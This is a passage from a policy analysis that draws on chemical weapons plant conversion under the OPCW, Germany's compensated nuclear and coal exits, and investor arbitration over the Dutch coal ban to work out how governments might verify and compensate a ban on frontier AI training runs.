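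All activity at the plant had to stop at once. The government then had 90 days to close it by disconnecting the equipment, blocking the pipes and cutting off road and rail access for heavy transport. Inspectors came within another month to check the inventory and attach seals. A plant already in civilian use could keep working while the OPCW considered its case, but only if the government certified that the specialized equipment and buildings were out of action.

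For any other plant, the government had to apply within four years of joining the Convention. It had to justify the request, including the economic need, name the chemicals the plant would handle, and explain how it would prevent the plant from becoming a standby weapons factory. OPCW inspectors visited within 90 days. The Conference, where every member has a vote, then decided after receiving a recommendation from the smaller Executive Council. If a member objected, the governments had up to 90 days to negotiate. After approval, the governments had 90 days to agree on how inspections would work, and conversion could not begin until they agreed.

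The owner had to destroy all specialized equipment and remove any features that set the buildings apart from ordinary ones. Specialized equipment includes the main production line, anything that would touch a warfare agent, and equipment that exceeds normal chemical industry standards, such as reactors made of special corrosion-resistant alloys. Under FAS's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, a building can count as specialized because of what it contains.

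The Convention also limits which chemicals a converted plant may handle. It sorts chemicals into three schedules, which OPCW's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (2025) summarizes. Schedule 1 covers chemicals with little or no peaceful use, Schedule 2 those with some legitimate uses but no large commercial production, and Schedule 3 those that industry makes in large quantities. A converted plant may not handle Schedule 2 chemicals at all, although ordinary factories may work with them if they declare them.

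For ten years after the OPCW certifies a conversion, its inspectors may enter the plant at any time, see everything and take samples. The Chemical Weapons Convention's Verification Annex left the OPCW's Executive Council to decide what monitoring would follow. In 2012 the OPCW decided that each plant would receive at least one more inspection and then five more years of monitoring, according to the British business ministry's *Annual Report for 2018 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (BEIS, 2019).

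Each government pays to destroy its own plants and, unless the Executive Council decides otherwise, pays for the inspections too. Article V doesn't determine how a government should divide these costs with a private owner.

### Plants declared, destroyed and converted

Fourteen countries declared 97 chemical weapons plants. Thirteen of the countries destroyed 74 plants between them, and five converted the other 23, so some countries did both. Conversion was meant for exceptional cases, but countries used it for nearly a quarter of the plants.

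Some of the work finished late. The Convention set deadlines of April 2003 for converting plants and April 2007 for destroying them. At the end of 2010, 64 of the 70 declared plants had certificates of destruction or conversion, according to OPCW's *Summary of Verification Activities in 2010* (2011). Five of the other six were in Iraq, which had joined only in 2009, but the sixth was in Russia, a member since December 1997. Syria joined in 2013 and declared more plants. By the end of 2018, inspectors had verified the destruction or conversion of every declared plant (OPCW, 2019).

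Inspections became less frequent. The OPCW inspected Britain's former weapons plants 19 times from 1997 to 2000, 11 times in the next 14 years, and not at all from 2015 to 2018. The last British plant under monitoring was Rhydymwyn, a wartime mustard gas works in North Wales. The OPCW stopped monitoring it in 2018 because nothing at the site had changed. The OPCW still monitors seven of the 23 converted plants, according to NACWC, India's national authority for the Convention.

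OPCW (2025) records only two inspections of converted plants in 2024, both in Libya. They took 25 inspector-days out of 3,530 that year.

### Rabta

Those two plants are parts of one complex at Rabta. Libya built it in the 1980s with help from European suppliers and passed it off as a pharmaceutical factory. The French firm De Dietrich supplied glass-lined vessels for corrosive reactions (NTI's *Libya Chemical Facilities*). Drug makers also use such vessels, which made both the cover story and the later conversion plausible.

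When Libya joined the Convention in early 2004, the April 2003 deadline for converting plants had already passed. With help from the United States, Britain and Italy, Libya proposed a new rule for countries that joined late. The Executive Council would set a deadline for their conversion requests, and the countries would have to finish converting within six years of joining.

The proposal led to a dispute over procedure. A technical change to the annex takes effect if the Executive Council recommends it and no member objects within 90 days, while an amendment requires a special conference and separate ratifications. The OPCW's legal adviser was preparing a paper that would classify the change as technical, according to a US diplomatic cable of July 2004 in Scoop's *Cablegate*. France and Germany disagreed with the approach. A German diplomat said that past "illegal" transfers of equipment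 to Libya made Rabta a dilemma for politicians at home, and Germany said informally that it would rather see the plant destroyed. Twelve countries, eight of them African, sponsored the proposal. Several sponsors spoke of the medicines Rabta could make for Africa.

France and Germany did not block the change. The Executive Council backed it unanimously in October, according to a cable the American ambassador, Javits, sent to Washington (*Cablegate*). In November the Conference approved Rabta's conversion on condition that the change took effect, and gave Libya three years from the date it took effect to complete the conversion (OPCW's *Request by the Libyan Arab Jamahiriya* (2004)). The change took effect on January 31, 2005, so Libya had until January 2008.

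Four months before that deadline, the work was well behind. According to an American account in Scoop's *Cablegate* (2007), Libya's representative, Dr. Hesnawy, told diplomats that Libya had put building the pharmaceutical production lines ahead of meeting the Convention's requirements, and that more money would not have helped. He was displeased that the European Union had "noted with disappointment" the delay. On their third visit, inspectors had asked for a list of the equipment in several additional buildings, but this seemed to have little effect on the schedule.

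Another dispute concerned the sandbag wall around the site, which looked military. Libya had agreed to tear it down but now wanted to keep it. Hesnawy said that dust from the demolition could damage sensitive equipment and that the wall kept out sandstorms. Libya offered to disguise the wall with palm trees.

In November 2009, Hesnawy expected to finish the conversion by the end of the year, according to another cable in Scoop's *Cablegate*. The OPCW certified it in 2010, about two years after the original deadline. Inspectors visited the pharmaceutical factory again in November 2024, according to Libyan Express' *Libya reinstated to Chemical Weapons Watchdog*.

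The owner of a data center would have the same reason as Libya to put the profitable work first. A government could prevent this by letting the owner sell inference from a converted cluster only after inspectors confirm that the forbidden equipment is gone.

An AI agreement would also need a rule for countries that joined late and a quick way to update its technical definitions. Chips change much faster than chemical reactors, so a procedure that took years would leave the definitions out of date.

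### The same conditions for a data center

The table gives a possible version of each condition for AI.

| Condition | Weapons plant | Data center |
|---|---|---|
| Declared stock | Every plant since 1946, with capacity, equipment and spare parts | Every large cluster, with its chips, network plan and spare parts |
| Stopping work | Close the plant within 90 days | Save the run, then unplug and seal the training network within days |
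| Reason for converting | Compelling need | Presumed for any cluster with lawful work to do |
| Permitted uses | No Schedule 1 or 2 chemicals | Inference and scientific computing; other training only with approval |
| Specialized equipment | Destroy it | Remove the network that joins thousands of servers |
| Inspection period | Ten years, then at least one more visit and five years of monitoring | As long as the ban lasts |
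| Who pays | The government | The government, which may charge the owner for inspections |

Governments could express declared capacity in FLOP per year, much as the Convention uses tonnes. Colossus 1, at 40 percent of its peak speed, could perform about 3.5 × 10^27 FLOP in a year. The declaration would also have to cover chips the owner had sold or moved. Libya's experience shows why imports matter. In 2007, its officials knew that about 700 tons of Schedule 2 or 3 chemicals had been imported without being declared, but they didn't know which companies had imported them.

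"Compelling need" would be the wrong test for converting AI clusters. Destruction was a reasonable default for nerve gas plants because they have little value for other uses. Colossus 1, by contrast, cost an estimated $12.9 billion and was serving Anthropic's customers within weeks. Nearly every owner of such a cluster could show an economic need to keep it, so conversion would become the norm and inspectors would have far more sites to visit.

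The Convention's schedules could be a model for regulating different kinds of computing. Frontier training would correspond to Schedule 1. Smaller training runs and reinforcement learning would resemble Schedule 2, because they have lawful uses but can also help build a forbidden model. Inference would belong in Schedule 3. If the rules followed the Convention, a converted cluster could not do even the smaller runs that other data centers could do freely. Inspection would be simpler, because any training there would break the rules. The ban would cost the owner little if the cluster was full of paying customers, but much more if the owner had planned to use it for small models.

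Defining specialized equipment is harder. The chips are a training cluster's main production line, so the chemical definition, taken literally, would require destroying them. But a cluster can't do inference without them, so a workable rule would treat the chips as standard equipment. The best candidate for removal is the upper part of the cluster's network, which inference hardly uses.

If networking made up 10 to 20 percent of the cost of Colossus 1, and half of that went to the upper layers of the network, the owner would lose equipment that cost $0.6 billion to $1.3 billion. Owners could recover some of that money by selling the switches to the joint project, which would have a lawful use for them, whereas no one had a lawful use for a nerve gas line. But data centers everywhere use similar switches and cables, so an owner could buy replacements, and inspectors would need to check deliveries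 as well as the inventory.

The timetable for clusters would have to be much shorter. If the inspection, negotiations and agreement each took the full 90 days, a plant would wait nine months before conversion could begin. In the earlier example, a chip earned about $750 a month after running costs in the first year after a ban. Nine idle months would cost about $6,750 per chip, or $675 million for 100,000 chips. The Convention's exception for plants already in civilian use offers a better model. A cluster could keep serving customers while its application was pending, as long as the upper network was unplugged and sealed.

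The owner of a converted AI site would replace most of its chips before a ten-year inspection period ended, and could install a new training network with the replacements. If governments wanted a fixed inspection period, it should restart each time the owner replaced the hardware. Inspecting for as long as the ban lasted would be simpler.

The government should pay the inspectors, because inspectors who bill the owner directly may come to depend on its goodwill. The government could recover the cost through a fee on all large clusters. The Convention has no rule on paying the owner for the removed network.

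### How quickly a converted cluster could return

Article V requires a converted plant to be no easier to turn into a chemical weapons plant than any other peaceful facility that doesn't use Schedule 1 chemicals. A pharmaceutical factory without the specialized equipment meets this standard because its owner would have to build a new production line to make weapons.

A converted cluster that kept its training network would fail a comparison with a data center built only for inference, because its owner could return to training by loading different software. But many ordinary cloud data centers also have training networks, since customers rent them for smaller training runs. The converted cluster would pass a comparison with one of those, even though both could start a frontier run the next day.

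The Convention partly addresses this problem by covering ordinary industry as well. In 2024, the OPCW carried out 200 inspections at civilian chemical sites. An AI agreement would likewise have to cover any data center large enough for frontier training, regardless of its past use.

A test based on time would be clearer than a comparison with other buildings. The annex already has one for weapons plants that governments temporarily turned into plants for destroying weapons. Restarting production there had to take at least as long as at a plant that was closed and under maintenance. For a data center, governments could calculate the warning they would have before a forbidden run was complete:

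warning = time to restore the network + time to finish the run − time until inspectors notice

This example assumes that the owner of the cluster of 100,000 H100s needs one day to return to training if the network is intact and 90 days if it is gone. Inspectors who are always present would notice the attempt after a day. The annex allows at most four visits a year to a weapons plant awaiting destruction. If visits to the cluster were that frequent and evenly spaced, an owner who started right after one would have 91 days before the next.

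| Training limit | Network intact, inspectors always present | Network intact, four visits a year | Network removed, four visits a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^27 FLOP | 290 days | 200 days | 289 days |
| 10^26 FLOP | 29 days | None | 28 days |
| 10^24 FLOP | 7 hours | None | None |

With a limit of 10^27, the size of the run protects the ban better than the conversion does, because the owner can restart training at once but needs most of a year to finish. That leaves time to cut the power or get a court order. At 10^26, either permanent inspectors or removal of the network gives about a month's warning, but at 10^24 neither gives enough warning to be useful.

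These figures rest on assumptions that favor the inspectors. The owner could finish sooner by resuming from a checkpoint of an unfinished run or by using newer chips. An owner who trained only at night, when demand for inference is low, would take longer but might be harder to notice, because some training looks much like inference.

### Whether inspectors could watch every large cluster

Supporters of continued inspection can reply that it doesn't matter how easily a cluster can return to training, because large clusters are few and easy to find. Chemical inspectors have a much harder job. In 2010, they visited 125 sites in the broadest category of civilian chemical plants, only 3 percent of the total, which implies about 4,000 sites. At that rate, each site would be inspected about once every 33 years.

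The reply is strong if the training limit is high. Reaching 10^27 FLOP within a year takes about 80,000 H100s running at 40 percent of their peak speed. If each uses as much power as a chip at Colossus 1, together they draw about 100 megawatts. A site that size needs a large grid connection or its own power plant, and satellites can see its cooling equipment. Reaching 10^24 FLOP in a year takes only 80 chips, which fit in a single room and use about as much electricity as 80 American homes. Inspectors under the MIRI agreement therefore could not rely on satellites, because they would have to find clusters only slightly larger than 16 H100s.

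Permanent inspection is also affordable. In 2010 the OPCW used 13,932 inspector-days to keep inspectors at 12 chemical weapons destruction sites, an average of about three inspectors per site every day. The same presence at 50 large clusters would take about 58,000 inspector-days a year, three times the OPCW's total for 2010. At an assumed $2,500 per inspector-day, it would cost $145 million a year, less than four days of the rent Anthropic first agreed to pay SpaceX. The harder problem might be finding enough inspectors who understand AI training.

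The declarations are less reliable. Libya's new authorities reported two chemical weapons sites that Muammar Qadhafi had kept hidden, according to NTI's *Libya Chemical Overview*. In Syria, the OPCW verified the destruction of all declared weapons but could never confirm that the declaration was complete. Syria had declared 26 sites, and the OPCW has since received information about more than 100 others (Global Issues' *Syria signals renewed cooperation on chemical weapons destruction* (2026)). A 100-megawatt data center would be harder to hide, but a government could deny inspectors access or claim that the site only ran inference.

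For such disputes, the Convention lets any member demand a short-notice inspection anywhere in another member's territory, and only a three-quarters vote of the Executive Council can stop it. As of 2025, no member had used this right, even against Syria. An AI agreement should therefore make visits to every large data center routine, so that no government has to accuse another before inspectors can go in.

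Inspectors also can't stop a government that decides to leave the agreement. If it held ten clusters like the one in the table and could link them well enough to train as one, it could reach 10^27 FLOP in about 29 days. Removing the networks would delay this by up to three months. Countries that trust each other, or a government dealing only with its own labs, could reasonably leave the networks in place and rely on permanent inspectors. Rival governments would have good reason to insist on removing the networks as well as having inspectors.

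## Paying owners to close: Germany's coal and nuclear exits

The Chemical Weapons Convention left each government to decide what a private owner should get for a closed plant. Germany has compensated owners in three ways since 2011. It paid four nuclear companies about €2.4 billion after ten years of disputes, and negotiated €4.35 billion for two producers of lignite, a soft brown coal. It also held auctions in which the owners of 41 other coal plants agreed to stop burning coal in exchange for a total of roughly €0.8 billion.

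### Nuclear power

In 2002 Germany decided to end nuclear power. The law gave each plant an allowance of electricity it could still generate, rather than a closing date, and owners could transfer allowances between plants. In late 2010 a new government raised the allowances enough to keep the plants open 12 years longer on average. In summer 2011, after the Fukushima accident in Japan that March, parliament cancelled the extra allowances and gave every plant a fixed closing date. A newspaper estimate cited by Clean Energy Wire put the companies' claims at about €19 billion.

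The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of the First Senate of 6 December 2016* (2016) found most of the nuclear exit lawful. The court did not consider it an expropriation, because neither the state nor anyone else had acquired the plants. It also held that the companies had no right to payment for the 12 extra years, which they had gained through a political decision and not through their own effort.

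The court did object to how the original allowances were treated. Parliament had granted them in 2002 to make up for the loss of unlimited operation, but RWE and Vattenfall could no longer use all of theirs before the closing dates. Together the two companies would lose about eight and a half years of one plant's output. They could have sold the surplus, but the only likely buyers, E.ON and EnBW, could largely have set the price, so the court didn't accept a sale as a reasonable alternative. A lab that could sell its training cluster only to the joint project might make the same argument.

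The state also owed compensation for investments the companies made because of the extension. The court protected only money spent between October 28, 2010, when parliament voted for the extension, and March 16, 2011, when the government announced a moratorium. The court wrote that until parliament votes, "investors act at their own risk", so companies could not rely on a coalition agreement or a draft bill.

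Parliament first tried to correct this in 2018, but the same court rejected the attempt two years later. The government and the companies settled in 2021. World Nuclear News' *Germany agrees compensation for nuclear phaseout* lists €1.425 billion for Vattenfall, €880 million for RWE, €80 million for EnBW and €42.5 million for E.ON. The total was about an eighth of the original claims.

Nearly all of the settlement paid for unused allowances, at €33.22 per megawatt-hour. RWE received €860 million for these, according to the Bundesumweltministerium, Germany's environment ministry, which leaves €20 million for its investments. EnBW and E.ON received money only for investments (Greentech Media). Investments therefore accounted for about €143 million, or 6 percent of the settlement.

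By this reasoning, a training ban that let labs keep their chips would not be an expropriation, but a joint project that took the chips would have to pay for them. A lab would have its strongest claim if a government had passed a law inviting it to build a training cluster, then banned the training months later. Courts elsewhere might decide differently, and ten years would be too long for a lab to wait for the money.

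### Auctions for hard coal

The nuclear lawsuits were still going on when Germany began planning its coal exit, and the government wanted to avoid more of them. In January 2019 a commission of unions, environmental groups, energy companies and coal regions proposed paying owners to close early. Parliament largely agreed, and the Coal Exit Act of July 2020 set a 2038 deadline for ending coal power and created seven auctions for hard coal and small lignite plants.

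*Coal Phase-Out in Germany* (Scott, Ngo Thuy et al., 2022) describes how Germany auctioned payments for closing coal plants. The grid regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, announced how many megawatts it wanted to close, and owners submitted sealed bids for the payment per megawatt they would accept, up to a legal ceiling. The regulator divided each bid by the plant's average yearly CO2 emissions per megawatt and accepted the lowest results first, until it had enough capacity. From the second round, it added a penalty to the bids of plants that the grid needed, most of them in the south. Each winner received the amount it had bid and had to stop burning coal by a fixed date, but it could convert the plant to gas or biomass.

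The law discouraged owners from waiting to close. The maximum payment fell over time, and from the fifth round the regulator could fill any shortfall by ordering the oldest plants to stop burning coal, with no payment to their owners. After the seventh round, it would use only such orders.

The results for the first four rounds come from Scott and colleagues, those for the fifth and sixth from Enerdata, and those for the last from Bundesnetzagentur's *Results of final coal phase-out tendering process* (2023):

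| Round | Ceiling per MW | MW sought | MW accepted | Winning bids per MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (September 2020) | €165,000 | 4,000 | 4,788 | €6,047 to €150,000 |
| 2 (January 2021) | €155,000 | 1,500 | 1,514 | €0 to €59,000 |
| 3 (April 2021) | €155,000 | 2,481 | 2,133 | €0 to €155,000 |
| 4 (October 2021) | €116,000 | 433 | 532 | €75,000 to €116,000 |
| 5 (March 2022) | €107,000 | 1,223 | 1,016 | €0 to €107,000 |
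| 6 (2022) | €98,000 | 698 | 472 | €98,000 |
| 7 (2023) | €89,000 | 542 | 280 | €45,000 to €85,200 |

Competition kept the price down at first. The average winning bid in the first round was €66,259, or 40 percent of the ceiling. The third round attracted too few bids, so every bidder won, and the average rose to €102,799 (Bundesnetzagentur, *Results of third coal phase-out tendering process*, 2021). The fifth round also attracted too few bids, but the average was only about €45,000. Bidders could not have known that they would all win, and by then a plant that lost risked being closed without payment.

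The regulator carried out that threat when the last round fell 262 megawatts short. It ordered EnBW's HLB7 plant, which had a capacity of nearly 780 megawatts, to stop burning coal, and paid no compensation. A plant that size could have earned €69 million at the ceiling price.

The first five auction rounds cost about €700 million for 10 gigawatts, according to the Hertie School's *Coal phase-out auctions have cost Germany only about 700 million euros* (2023). That is €70,000 per megawatt, less than 5 percent of the law's benchmark of €1.5 million per megawatt for investment in a plant.

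The ranking rule could favor closing modern plants over older ones that emit more CO2 per unit of electricity. Suppose that, for each megawatt, a modern plant emits 4,000 tonnes a year and its owner asks for €80,000, while an old plant emits 1,500 tonnes and its owner asks for €45,000. The modern plant wins because closing it costs €20 per tonne, compared with €30 for the old one, but it emits more only because it runs more hours. In the first round, three units built in 2014 and 2015 made up about half of the accepted capacity. Older plants then ran more often to replace them.

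Some of the money may also have gone to plants that would have closed anyway. Keeping a coal plant open costs an estimated €30,000 to €50,000 per megawatt a year, so an average payment in the first round covered more than a year of upkeep. Scott and colleagues think a few owners may have kept unprofitable plants open in the hope of winning a payment, though they call this a high-risk strategy. In *The economics of coal phaseouts*, Srivastav and Zaehringer (2024) add that winners in the first round had only a month to stop, which suited owners who had already planned to close.

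### A negotiated price for lignite

RWE and LEAG owned most of Germany's large lignite plants, so an auction would have had little competition. Each plant also usually stands next to the mine that supplies it, so closing one affects the other. The government therefore negotiated compensation with the two companies, and parliament wrote the amounts into the law, with €2.6 billion for RWE and €1.75 billion for LEAG.

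The government published no formula for these amounts, and critics suspected that it was paying for profits the plants would never have made. Power companies in the European Union must buy a permit for every tonne of CO2 they emit, and the price of a permit rose from about €15 in mid-2018 to more than €80 by early 2022. A lignite plant emits roughly a tonne per megawatt-hour, so the increase added about €65 to the cost of each megawatt-hour. Electricity prices rose too, so the plants were not necessarily losing money, but nobody could say in 2020 what they would earn in the 2030s.

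In March 2021 the European Commission, which polices government aid to companies, opened an investigation because it doubted that the payments were proportionate. It approved RWE's in December 2023 (DW's *EU approves Germany's payments for early coal exit* (2023)) and LEAG's in November 2025, on different terms. About €1.2 billion of LEAG's payment covers fixed costs such as support for workers and restoring the mines. The other €550 million or so is for lost profits and depends on later market conditions, including carbon prices, as World Energy reported when the two sides agreed in principle. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission approves up to €1.75 billion German measure to support LEAG* confirms that an approved formula will determine the lost profits.

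A formula of this kind would suit AI labs, whose future profits are at least as hard to predict. But the German agreement, which dates from 2021, could take effect only in November 2025, according to Energie-Chronik's *Agreement on ending lignite-fired power generation can finally come into force* (2025). A delay that long would be a problem for AI labs, because a chip that loses 30 percent of its value each year would lose about three-quarters of it in four years.

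The government promised coal regions about €40 billion through 2038, roughly eight times the payments to hard coal and lignite companies combined. The money was for early retirement, transport, broadband, research institutes and similar projects. Data centers employ far fewer people than coal mines, so a training ban would need much less regional aid.

### How the prospect of payment changes investment

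Economists call an asset stranded when a change in law, technology or markets destroys much of its value early. Owners who see the change coming invest less beforehand, which avoids waste, but the promise of compensation can lead them to keep investing. In 1984 Lawrence Blume, Daniel Rubinfeld and Perry Shapiro showed that full compensation leads landowners to build too much on land the government may take, because they no longer bear the risk. Suphi Sen and Marie-Theres von Schickfus found in 2020 that shareholders of German energy companies took the risk of coal closures into account but also expected compensation.

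The same thing could happen with chips. Suppose a chip costs $40,000. It will bring in $50,000 if training stays legal and $15,000 if a ban forces it into inference. If the lab thinks a ban is 60 percent likely, the expected income is

0.4 × $50,000 + 0.6 × $15,000 = $29,000

so the lab doesn't buy. Now suppose the government promises to take the chip and refund its price if there is a ban:

0.4 × $50,000 + 0.6 × $40,000 = $44,000

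The lab buys the chip even though, on average, it will bring in $11,000 less than it cost. With the refund, the lab would buy unless it was certain of a ban, whereas without the refund it would buy only if it thought the chance of a ban was below about 29 percent.

Srivastav and Zaehringer consider this danger small for coal. A new plant has more income to lose than an old one, so its owner has to bid higher and will probably lose the auction. Germany had also banned new coal plants. But the auction only offers this protection when bidders compete, and the German ranking rule weakened it by favoring modern plants. The ban on new plants would be hard to copy for AI, since labs would have lawful reasons to keep buying chips until frontier training was banned.

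Another German rule is easier to copy. Owners who had modernized a plant could move it down the list for unpaid closure by up to three years, but only for investments made between 2010 and 2019. The law passed in July 2020, so nobody could improve a plant's position by investing after seeing the rules.

### An auction for training capacity

Suppose governments pass a law that bans frontier training after two years but want some large clusters to stop sooner. They could hold an auction every six months and pay owners to give up training early. A winner would remove the upper layers of its cluster's network, admit inspectors and drop any legal claim over the ban. The winner could keep the chips for inference.

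In the first round, the governments want to retire 300,000 H100-equivalents six months after the law passes, which is 18 months early. The ceiling is $6,000 per H100-equivalent. In this invented example, each bid equals what the owner would lose:

| Owner | H100-equivalents | Bid for each | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100,000 | $1,500 | Wins $150 million |
| B | 80,000 | $2,400 | Wins $192 million |
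| C | 150,000 | $3,500 | Wins $525 million |
| D | 120,000 | $5,000 | Loses |
| E | 200,000 | No bid | Waits |

The governments pay $867 million and retire 330,000 H100-equivalents, which is slightly more than they wanted because they can't accept part of a cluster. Paying every winner the ceiling price would have cost $1.98 billion. In practice, owners would try to guess the highest winning bid. If A expected bids up to $3,500 to succeed, it might ask for $3,400 and collect $340 million. Paying every winner the lowest rejected bid, as in the rule described earlier for buying chips, would remove this incentive for an owner with only one cluster.

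If the governments wanted the chips for the joint project, bids would be much higher, because owners would lose their inference income too. The chip valued earlier was still worth about $15,100 after a ban, so C would want at least $18,600 for a similar one.

The ceiling has to fall fast enough in the second round that waiting doesn't pay. By then, D would give up only 12 months of training, so its loss would drop from $5,000 to about $3,300. With a ceiling of $4,500, D could gain up to $1,200 per H100-equivalent by waiting, compared with at most $1,000 in the first round. Lowering the ceiling to $4,000, in proportion to the time left, would cut the possible gain to about $700. Training chips also lose value as newer ones come out, so the ceiling should probably fall even faster.

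### Where the auction would fail

If the governments in the example wanted 450,000 H100-equivalents, they would need A, B, C and D. Owners who realized this could all bid the ceiling price and collect $2.7 billion, although they would lose only about $1.5 billion. Something similar happened in the sixth coal auction, when the regulator received two bids and accepted one at the ceiling price (Enerdata's *Germany awards contract for the closure of Onyx's Zolling coal plant*).

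A few companies control most of the largest AI clusters, so governments might have to negotiate with them, as Germany did with lignite plant owners. Alberta also negotiated with its three major coal plant owners and set aside a little over 1 billion Canadian dollars to pay them. If a lab rents its cluster, the lab and the cluster's owner would both have to agree to the price, because the lab would have to give up the training and the owner may lose the rent.

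An auction could also pay the wrong owners. A coal plant has few uses besides generating power and heat, so closing one nearly always ends some production of either. But the owner of a cluster that only runs inference would lose almost nothing by giving up training. That owner could underbid every real frontier lab, and governments would pay to stop training that nobody had planned. Governments should therefore admit only clusters that did large training runs in the year before the first serious announcement, and check this against the training logs. The same cutoff date would exclude chips that labs bought just to collect the payment. Without it, a lab would have plenty of time to buy some, since xAI had the first chips at Colossus running within four months.

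Germany fixed its ceilings on closure payments in 2020. The energy crisis of 2022 then made coal plants much more profitable, and owners lost interest in closing. By January 2023, the owners of 12 units that had won payments had declared a temporary return to the market, with the government's permission. These units made up 40 percent of the capacity bought until then, according to Frontier Economics' *How (not) to auction the phase-out of coal*. Chip rents can change just as quickly, so the law should tie the ceiling to a published index of rents. Governments should also pay in installments and stop if training resumes, because a cluster can return to training more easily than a demolished plant can return to burning coal.

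Srivastav and Zaehringer suggest letting owners name a different price for each closing date. This would help a lab in the middle of a training run, which might want $3,500 per H100-equivalent to stop in March but only $1,200 to stop in July, when the run is over. The governments could then choose the cheapest combination of dates that met their targets.

They also describe a system in which owners pay the government for a limited number of tradable permits to burn coal. For AI, governments could sell permits for frontier training and reduce the total amount allowed to zero by the date of the ban. This would raise money, and governments would not have to estimate anyone's losses. But the richest lab could buy most of the permits and use them for one enormous run, so governments would also have to limit the size of each run.

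## Claims by foreign investors: the Dutch coal ban and the Devas cases

The Netherlands banned coal power without offering the energy company RWE any compensation, and RWE responded with a €1.4 billion claim under a treaty that lets foreign investors take governments to arbitration. Germany, which passed its own coal law seven months after the Dutch ban, agreed to pay RWE €2.6 billion for closing its lignite plants early. After a training ban, foreign owners of labs or data centers might bring similar claims, but some of the largest AI investments aren't protected by any treaty.

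### What an investment treaty promises

In an investment treaty, governments promise to protect each other's investors. An investor that thinks a government has broken the promise can start investor-state arbitration without asking its own government for help. Usually each side picks one arbitrator and a third presides. Neither side has an ordinary right of appeal, and courts in most countries will help a winning investor collect.

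An investor is normally a citizen or company of one member country with assets in another. Shares count as assets, so a foreign parent can claim for harm to its local subsidiary. Companies can also invest through a subsidiary in a third country that has a suitable treaty with the host country, provided they do so before a dispute is foreseeable. In 2015 a tribunal rejected the tobacco company Philip Morris's challenge to Australia's plain-packaging law because the dispute was already foreseeable when the company moved its Australian business under a Hong Kong company.

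Most claims rely on two promises. One is that the government will pay for anything it expropriates. That promise also covers indirect expropriation, in which the owner keeps the property but a government measure destroys nearly all its value. The other is fair and equitable treatment, which rules out arbitrary or discriminatory conduct. Many tribunals also use it to protect investors who relied on a specific official assurance.

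The government has two main defenses. Under the police powers doctrine, a state owes nothing for losses caused by genuine, non-discriminatory regulation that protects the public, for example from a health hazard. Many treaties also have an exception for essential security interests, and its exact wording can decide a case. If the investor wins, the tribunal tries to award enough compensation to put the investor in the financial position it would have had without the breach. This can include lost profits.

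### How the coal arbitrations ended

The Dutch law of December 2019 gave each plant a closing date based on its efficiency. RWE's old Amer plant had to stop burning coal by January 2025. RWE's Eemshaven plant and Uniper's MPP3, in the port of Rotterdam, have until January 2030.

RWE began arbitration in early 2021 and Uniper in April (the Climate Litigation Database's *The Netherlands v. RWE and Uniper (Anti-Arbitration Injunctions)*). Both brought their claims under the Energy Charter Treaty, which protects investments in energy. Uniper never disclosed the size of its claim, according to BNN Bloomberg (2022), but the Dutch research group SOMO put it at €1 billion in *Dutch court dismisses damage claims by RWE and Uniper*.

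The companies were German, and the EU's highest court had ruled in 2018 that investors from one EU country may not take another to arbitration under a treaty between the two. It reasoned that private tribunals would then interpret EU law outside the control of the EU's courts. In 2021 it extended the ruling to the Energy Charter Treaty. Arbitrators had mostly ignored objections of this kind, so the Netherlands went to the German courts, which can declare an arbitration inadmissible on a request made before the tribunal is complete. The Netherlands filed its request against RWE 23 days before the tribunal was complete.

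A Cologne court sided with the Netherlands, while a Berlin court had rejected a similar request in a case about offshore wind, according to the law firm Freshfields. The Federal Court of Justice's *Decision I ZB 75/22* (July 2023) held that RWE's arbitration was inadmissible, but the court refused to rule out every future arbitration between the two sides.

Uniper had already withdrawn at the request of the German government, which had taken over its parent company in late 2022 (SOMO, 2023). RWE then withdrew too, with Dutch consent, according to *High-profile coal phase-out intra-EU arbitration discontinued* (International Institute for Sustainable Development, 2024). The tribunal in RWE's case refused to order the company to pay the Netherlands' costs (LexisNexis, *RWE’s €1.4bn ICSID ECT claim against the Netherlands discontinued*, 2024).

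No treaty tribunal decided whether the Netherlands owed compensation. A European lab with a data center in another EU country would face the same obstacle to arbitration. Some investors have tried to avoid it by arbitrating outside the EU. In June 2026 the Dutch Supreme Court heard a case on whether Dutch courts can order an investor to help end an arbitration based in Britain (Loyens & Loeff's *Representation in intra-EU investment arbitration proceedings before the Dutch Supreme Court*).

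### What the Dutch courts decided about compensation

The companies had also sued in the Netherlands, relying on the right to property in the European Convention on Human Rights. The Hague District Court rejected all their claims in three judgments on November 30, 2022 (Levashova (2023), in *Climate Litigation and Responsible Business Conduct in the Dutch District Court*). It found the ban foreseeable and treated the long transition as a form of compensation because the plants could keep earning until they had to stop. The court also considered uncertain profits a normal part of energy markets (Geert (2022), in *Dutch court denies RWE, Uniper damages for coal phase out*).

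The Hague Court of Appeal (Gerechtshof Den Haag, 2025) reached the same result in June 2025 but relied less on the transition. In Uniper's case, it asked whether the law struck a fair balance between the public interest and the owner's rights. It considered how badly the ban hurt Uniper, whether the company should have expected it, when it would start and how well it would work.

Uniper argued that the ban amounted to expropriation because MPP3 would be worthless without coal. The court considered whether any meaningful use or economic interest would remain in the business as a whole. Uniper also had a lease of more than 79 years on a valuable port site, where it planned to make hydrogen, and had built a large energy storage system nearby. Uniper wrote in its sustainability report: "Coal-fired power generation has no future at Uniper. But the facilities themselves do." The court found no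 expropriation, even if the plant itself had to close.

If SpaceX later claimed that a training ban had made its chips worthless, a government could likewise quote the company's assurance that other customers would take Anthropic's capacity.

For the rest of the analysis, the court assumed the worst case for Uniper, in which its plant, which had cost about €1.6 billion, closed around 15 years after opening. Uniper still lost, mainly because of what it knew when it made its final decision to build in April 2009. The government had said for years that new coal plants would be acceptable only if they captured nearly all their CO2, and it wanted this by about 2020. In 2007 a minister wrote that emissions from coal plants would eventually become incompatible with Dutch climate goals. Uniper itself had told Rotterdam that full-scale capture should be feasible by 2020.

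Uniper replied that ministers had also encouraged it to invest. In 2003 the economics minister had written that anyone considering a coal plant needed to be certain it could still run in 15 years. The court held that such encouragement didn't cancel the climate conditions. It reasoned that a large energy company should have realized the state might ban coal if carbon capture failed, even though nobody had mentioned a ban. The court gave some weight to the ten-year transition, but much more to the fact that Uniper could have foreseen a ban.

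RWE's claim for the Amer plant, originally €62 million, was even weaker. The plant already burned about 80 percent biomass when the law passed and 100 percent when the ban took effect. In another judgment that day, the Gerechtshof Den Haag (2025) therefore saw the ban as a limit on switching back to coal. A lab that moved its chips to inference before a training ban might weaken its claim in the same way.

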